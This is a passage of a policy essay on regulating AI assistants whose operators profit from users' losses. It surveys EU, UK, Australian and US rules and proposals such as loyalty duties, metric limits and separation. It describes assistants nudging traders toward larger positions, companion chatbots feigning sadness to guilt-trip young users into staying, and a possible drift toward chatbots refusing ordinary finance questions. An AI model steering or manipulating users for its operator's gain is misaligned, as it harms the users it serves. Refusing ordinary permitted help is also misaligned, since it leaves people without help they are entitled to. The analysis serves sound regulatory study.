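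The right won't help much with brokers. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* puts the threshold for designation at 45 million monthly users in the EU, more than 180 times the number of active customers Plus500 had in 2025. Getting a broker's logs will usually require a demand from a financial regulator or a court.

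## Which rules could govern these assistants

A regulator that obtains a broker's records still needs a rule to judge them by. Cedar, the invented broker whose assistant led customers into larger positions, told them nothing false and never instructed the assistant to make them lose money. Whether it broke the law would depend largely on where its customers lived.

### The law in December 2026

The table lists the main rules and bills and shows whether each would apply to an assistant like Cedar's, whose operator takes the other side of its users' trades.

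| Rule | Status | Would it reach Cedar's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU investment rules | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Only if it manipulates users and causes significant harm |
| UK Consumer Duty | In force since July 2023 | Yes |
| Australian best-interests duty | In force | Yes, if its advice is personal |
| Australian design and distribution duties | In force since October 2021 | Yes, even if it gives no advice |
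| US SEC proposal on predictive technology | Withdrawn in June 2025 | No |
| US AI AGENT Act | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 | Probably not |
| California's companion law, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Probably not |
| New York's chatbot law, S9051B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rarely |

MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, requires firms to act in their clients' best interests and to take all appropriate steps to prevent or manage conflicts of interest. A firm may rely on disclosing a conflict only when those steps are not enough. ESMA confirmed in a May 2024 public statement that these duties apply to firms that use AI. Cedar would therefore have to justify keeping a version of its assistant that cost customers more. In its guidance, ESMA advises firms to hedge at least some of their exposure, but the law doesn't forbid an unhedged book.

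The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines for breaking these bans can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An assistant that talked like EuropeFX's account managers would probably break them. Cedar's assistant probably wouldn't, because it only used a large position as its example, and the average customer lost an extra €120 over three months, which a court might not consider significant.

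In Britain, the FCA relies on its existing rules and does not plan extra ones for AI. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The duty suits Cedar's case better than a ban on manipulation, because a regulator wouldn't have to show that the assistant tricked anyone. Cedar could have foreseen the harm by looking at its customers' results.

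The British rules may still change. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July, made seven recommendations, the first of which was to "secure and adapt" the boundary between regulated and unregulated services. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA would review that boundary within three to six months, so by early January 2027. Meanwhile, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, set out what the FCA expects of firms whose AI agents act for customers as well as answering them. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

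Australian law comes closest to a loyalty rule for software. Anyone who gives a retail client personal financial advice must act in the client's best interests and put those interests ahead of their own when the two conflict. When a firm offers personal advice through a computer program, the Corporations Act treats the firm as the adviser. Under the test Justice Beach applied to AGM Markets, an assistant that reads a customer's account before suggesting a trade is very likely giving personal advice, whatever the broker calls it. Separate design and distribution duties require a firm that issues CFDs to define which customers they suit and take reasonable steps to keep its sales within that group.

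In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on this problem. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to "eliminate or neutralize" the effect of conflicts of interest when they use predictive technology with investors. Firms would also have needed written policies and records (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2023). The industry's objection is in the title of the Financial Services Institute's *Recent Predictive Data Analytics SEC Rule Proposal Could Have Chilling Effect* (2023). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and would have to issue a new one to pursue such a rule, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

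Even if the SEC had adopted the rule, it would not have covered FXCM's currency trading, which the CFTC oversaw, or bookmakers, which the states regulate. Ordinary sports bets also fall outside the financial rules in the other countries, so gambling regulators are the main overseers of a bookmaker's assistant, even though the bookmaker profits directly when users lose.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. But Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly been about exaggerated marketing claims. Cedar made no such claims, and it is unclear whether the FTC would treat biased recommendations as unfair in themselves.

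### Laws on AI companions

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with AI companions and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry sets no rules, but the companies' answers could support later cases.

California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that an AI companion is not human and to publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content from them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). TechInformed reports that companions must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and that users who can show injury from a violation may sue. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and similar features that encourage excessive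 use, TechCrunch reported in 2025. The law therefore addresses some of the worst outcomes of heavy use but not the operator's incentive to encourage it.

California went further for children in September 2026 with a package of laws. Chatbot developers must assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the package also limits children's chatbot sessions.

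New York's law comes closest to regulating the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the bill's sponsor described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave and make them feel guilty to keep them talking. The law bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18 and for anyone whose age the operator has not checked, so it does not protect adults who have proved their age. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, according to *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

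The law's definition of a chatbot includes a trading assistant that will talk about anything, but an assistant that can discuss only the broker's products is exempt. Licensed brokers also normally check a customer's age before opening an account, so the law would seldom affect them.

### Making the assistant say who gains

The mildest rule would require disclosure. An assistant would have to tell each customer, before making its first recommendation, that its operator takes the other side of their trades and earns more when they lose. It would also have to answer truthfully whenever a customer asked how the operator makes money.

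The rule could also require each firm to publish the share of its income that comes from customers' trading losses. Alder and Birch, the two invented brokers, have the same 75% loss percentage, but Alder's share would be zero and Birch's would be 60%, because €1.2 million of Birch's €2 million income came from those losses and the rest from charges.

Experiments on warnings suggest that many customers would carry on despite them, and disclosure sometimes makes an adviser's recommendations worse. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that people can use a disclosure only if they have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to. Users also can't see the options an AI agent considered and rejected.

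A disclosure rule would help an investigator by making it a violation to stay silent about a conflict of interest. Falsely denying one is already a violation. The rule would place little burden on an honest firm, but Cedar could comply fully without changing its assistant.

The disclaimers British regulators want would tell customers less. In an October 2026 speech, the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked providers of general AI tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about financial information, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A customer who reads that an AI may make mistakes will check its facts, but a customer who checked Cedar's facts would have found them all correct.

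### A duty of loyalty

A stronger rule would require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin developed this idea for online companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must by law be loyal to the people who rely on them. Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position because people trust them with sensitive information and can't see how the companies use it. He proposed lighter duties than a doctor's, so a company could still earn money from advertising.

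Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They called a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest visible and gives priority to the user. They thought loyal products could have a competitive advantage. That seems plausible when users can recognise loyalty, but Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example shows how an honest firm can fail to win customers even after exposing its rival.

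Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) is the best-known criticism of giving companies a legal duty of loyalty to their users. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may want revenue that a company loyal to its users would give up. If the whole business depends on the conflict of interest, a strong duty to users would end the business, while a weak one might improve its reputation and change little else. Khan and Pozen also worried that the idea would distract lawmakers from limiting companies' market power and business models.

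Cedar's customers lose an average of €620 in three months with its own assistant and €500 with a neutral one. A weak duty, to do no worse than a neutral assistant, would save them an average of €120. But the most loyal advice to the average customer would be not to trade at all, which would save €620 and leave Cedar with no income. Khan and Pozen's objection therefore applies even more strongly to an unhedged broker than to the advertising companies they had in mind, since those companies can profit from satisfied users.

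Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that companies in health care and finance already manage duties to patients or clients alongside duties to shareholders. These replies address divided duties, but they don't explain how Cedar could make money from customers it must advise to leave.

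Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that developers and operators disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users in ways that materially harm them, use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. Their framework covers only agents that act on authority delegated by a user. It would cover an assistant that places trades, but it might not cover Cedar's assistant, which gives examples and leaves the customer to place the order.

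The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would create a similar duty in federal law. Under the June draft, an agent may not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The draft defines the agent as software and defines its provider separately, so this clause, read literally, doesn't cover a benefit to the provider. A second clause, which prohibits any reasonably foreseeable harm, would close much of that gap. Users could not waive these duties by accepting terms of service, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

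The bill concerns agents that act for users on platforms with more than 50 million American customers, far more than any broker or bookmaker discussed here has. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was pending in the Senate's commerce committee. Tech Policy Press cautioned that the technical systems the bill depends on are not yet in place.

A workable duty of loyalty would require an operator to test its assistant and correct biases it finds or should have found. A developer might object that no one can guarantee the loyalty of a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* answers that this would be an argument against releasing the assistant. But hard-to-inspect reasoning need not rule out release, because no one can inspect a human adviser's thoughts either, and the law judges advisers by their conduct.

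Australia's best-interests duty predates AGM and EuropeFX, and it didn't stop either firm from giving disloyal advice. The duty helps a court punish such advice afterward, but a firm that earns almost everything its customers lose may decide the risk is worth taking.

### Limits on what an operator may optimize

Cedar's customers lost more because Cedar compared twelve versions of its assistant by revenue. A rule against this might read, "An operator may not train or select a financial assistant by deposits, trading volume or customer losses." For AI companions, the banned measures could include minutes of use and messages sent after a goodbye.

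One possible rule could extend ESMA's limits on volume-based pay for sales staff to the scores used to develop an assistant. The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have moved in this direction by requiring firms to neutralize conflicts of interest, which a firm can hardly do while selecting its software for the revenue the conflict brings in.

However, an operator can easily find another score that leads to the same result. If Cedar can't use revenue to choose a version, it might choose the one whose users open the app most often, and frequent users may also trade more. Operators could switch to a new measure each time regulators banned one.

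A rule would be harder to evade if it let operators choose their scores but required them to check customers' results too. Cedar could keep a more profitable version only if its customers did no worse with it than with a neutral assistant. Under that rule, the €620 and €500 results would have disqualified the version Cedar chose. Small brokers might have to compare position sizes and leverage instead of customers' results. The rule should also require operators to keep the rejected versions and their test results, because otherwise nobody could check the choice later.

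### Separating the assistant from the broker

A regulator could remove a conflicted adviser instead of supervising it. A broker that keeps the other side of its customers' trades would have to leave personal recommendations to an independent firm, paid a flat fee that did not depend on how much customers traded or lost.

A broker could fake its separation from the assistant's supplier, as FXCM did with its supposedly outside market maker, so a separation rule would have to cover payments, loans and shared staff as well as ownership. It would also have to stop the broker from switching to a supplier that made it more money whenever the advice became too cautious, perhaps by letting customers choose the assistant.

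Customers would lose the convenience of a free assistant that already knows their account. But Cedar's free assistant costs them €40 a month more than a neutral one would. If an independent assistant gave neutral advice for €10 a month, the average customer would be €30 a month better off. Many would probably still prefer the free one, as Inderst and Ottaviani's model predicts for naive customers, because they would see the €10 fee but not the extra €40.

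The AI AGENT Act would encourage separation by giving people the right to use their own agent on large platforms. Extending that right to smaller brokers would require secure access to customers' accounts, and brokers would have some reason to worry that an outside agent might place faulty orders. An assistant that could read an account but not trade would avoid most of that risk and could still warn customers about their leverage.

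### Restricting what an assistant may promote

A regulator could also allow the broker's assistant but limit what it says about certain products. For example, the assistant could answer questions about CFDs but not suggest opening or enlarging a position, depositing more money or trading again after a loss.

Rules in the EU and Australia already ban bonuses for trading contracts for difference (CFDs), but an assistant's persuasion could replace some of the pressure to trade that those bonuses created. Limits on specific conduct are also easier to enforce, because regulators can search an assistant's logs for unprompted suggestions to deposit money far more easily than they can judge whether each suggestion served the user's interests.

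Promotion is harder to separate from an honest answer. If a customer asks, "What could I do with €500?", any reply will favour something. Li's experiment also showed that an assistant can influence a choice through the questions it asks, without praising a product. A rule against unprompted suggestions would not cover Cedar's assistant, because its customers asked how large a position to open.

A rule could require the assistant, when a customer asks for an example, to start with an unleveraged position, one no larger than the money in the account. A determined operator would look for other ways to influence customers, so leverage caps are a useful backstop. They limit the position a customer can open, however persuasive the assistant is.

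### Banning the combination

The strictest rule could prohibit operators from using an AI assistant to recommend a trade to a retail customer if the operator or an affiliate will keep the other side, without banning AI advisors in general. ESMA's guidance against leaving all trades unhedged supports such a ban, and its exemption for certain fully hedged binary options suggests that a broker might escape it by hedging fully.

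Cedar could comply with a ban on unhedged recommendations by hedging each recommended trade or by having its assistant stop making recommendations. Even if Cedar hedged everything, it would still earn more in charges with its current assistant than with a neutral one. The ban therefore wouldn't replace rules on volume-based scores or leverage.

The proposed rule would still allow explanations and warnings, such as telling customers that they are risking too much, so customers would keep the useful help that brokers might say a ban would take away. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A regulator can recognise a binary option from its terms, but whether a broker has hedged a CFD may change from one minute to the next. The regulator would therefore depend on brokers to report their hedging trades, which some in Australia failed to do.

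A narrow ban still seems better than a loyalty duty alone for an unhedged broker, because it removes the strongest incentive for bad advice instead of relying on the firm to resist it. The evidence doesn't support an equivalent ban on AI companions for adults, since experiments have found little or no average harm. Rules on particular practices, such as selling upgrades to users in distress, fit that evidence better.

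### When one firm builds the model and another deploys it

Cedar probably rents the model behind its assistant from a developer. If the advice is harmful, each company can blame the other. The developer may not know that Cedar doesn't hedge, and Cedar may not know how the developer trained the model.

Australian courts faced a similar argument over account managers and held the licence holders responsible for what their representatives did. British regulators take the same approach to software. Under the FCA's rules, a firm's senior managers answer for AI models in their area, including models that a third party supplied, according to LeapRate's *FCA AI Agent Statement* (2026). Karen Croxson of the competition regulator has said that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, as reported in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*.

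This helps customers, who need to pursue only the firm they dealt with. The firm can then try to recover money from the developer under their contract. It also makes sense in Cedar's case, because Cedar chose the assistant and received the income. The developer would bear more of the blame if it had advertised the model as suitable for advising retail traders, or had tuned it for brokers to increase deposits.

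American law is less settled. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) reports on a California law that bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defence in civil cases that the AI caused the harm on its own.

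Holding the operator liable doesn't help customers much if it has no money, as those of AGM and Union Standard discovered. Character.AI was in bankruptcy by October 2026. State attorneys general asked the court to require child-safety and privacy protections in any sale, because a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

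A rule could make developers liable whenever an operator can't pay damages, but developers would then be insuring brokers whose accounts they can't see. A fairer rule would require operators to carry insurance and to tell the developer if they profit from users' losses. A developer that knew an operator profited this way and supplied the model without testing it for biased advice would share the liability.

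### General chatbots outside financial regulation

An investor can avoid Cedar's assistant by asking a general chatbot, whose maker usually has no stake in the trade. But in Britain, that investor loses most financial protection, because general-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's remit. In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said they would have no formal recourse after acting on such a chatbot's investment advice, according to EconoTimes.

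Bringing every chatbot under financial regulation could do more harm than good. Developers might make their chatbots refuse ordinary questions about pensions or debt, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose a useful source of help. The Mills Review identified gaps in access to advice as one of the problems AI could reduce.

Whether the rules apply to a chatbot could depend on how its operator earns money. If the operator takes a referral fee from a broker, the chatbot's suggestion to open an account with that broker is a sales pitch. The FCA already looks at what an agent does rather than what its owner calls itself, and it lists financial promotions and credit broking among the activities that may need authorisation. Without such a rule, a broker could avoid regulation of its own assistant by closing it and paying the operator of a general chatbot for recommendations.

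A subscription chatbot also stops being a good second opinion on a broker's advice once it earns commissions on financial products. Regulators could require any chatbot that earns these commissions to meet a broker's standards, while leaving alone answers that earn no commission.

### Operators abroad

CFD brokers responded to leverage limits by moving customers to affiliates in other countries. AI assistants would make this easier, because a foreign broker could use one to serve customers in dozens of languages without hiring salespeople.

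Some laws already cover foreign companies. The EU's AI Act can apply to a foreign company if people use its system's output in the EU, and the FCA can act against anyone who offers regulated services in Britain without authorisation. But a fine has little effect on a company with no staff or money in the country. Australia may struggle to collect the penalties against Union Standard, even though that firm held an Australian licence.

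Regulators can do more through the local companies that a foreign operator needs, including app stores, payment firms and advertising platforms. A developer that rents out its model could also cut off an operator that a regulator had identified as illegal. Cutting off access wouldn't stop an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Such a model might well suit the operator, since the open models in Maier and colleagues' flight test often recommended the sponsor when asked to.

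Stopping the payments would probably hurt these brokers most, because a broker that can't take deposits has no customer money to win. Some customers would still find a way to pay, perhaps in cryptocurrency, and they would have little hope of getting their money back. A licensed broker would have much less reason to move its customers to a foreign affiliate if it were responsible for the advice they got there.
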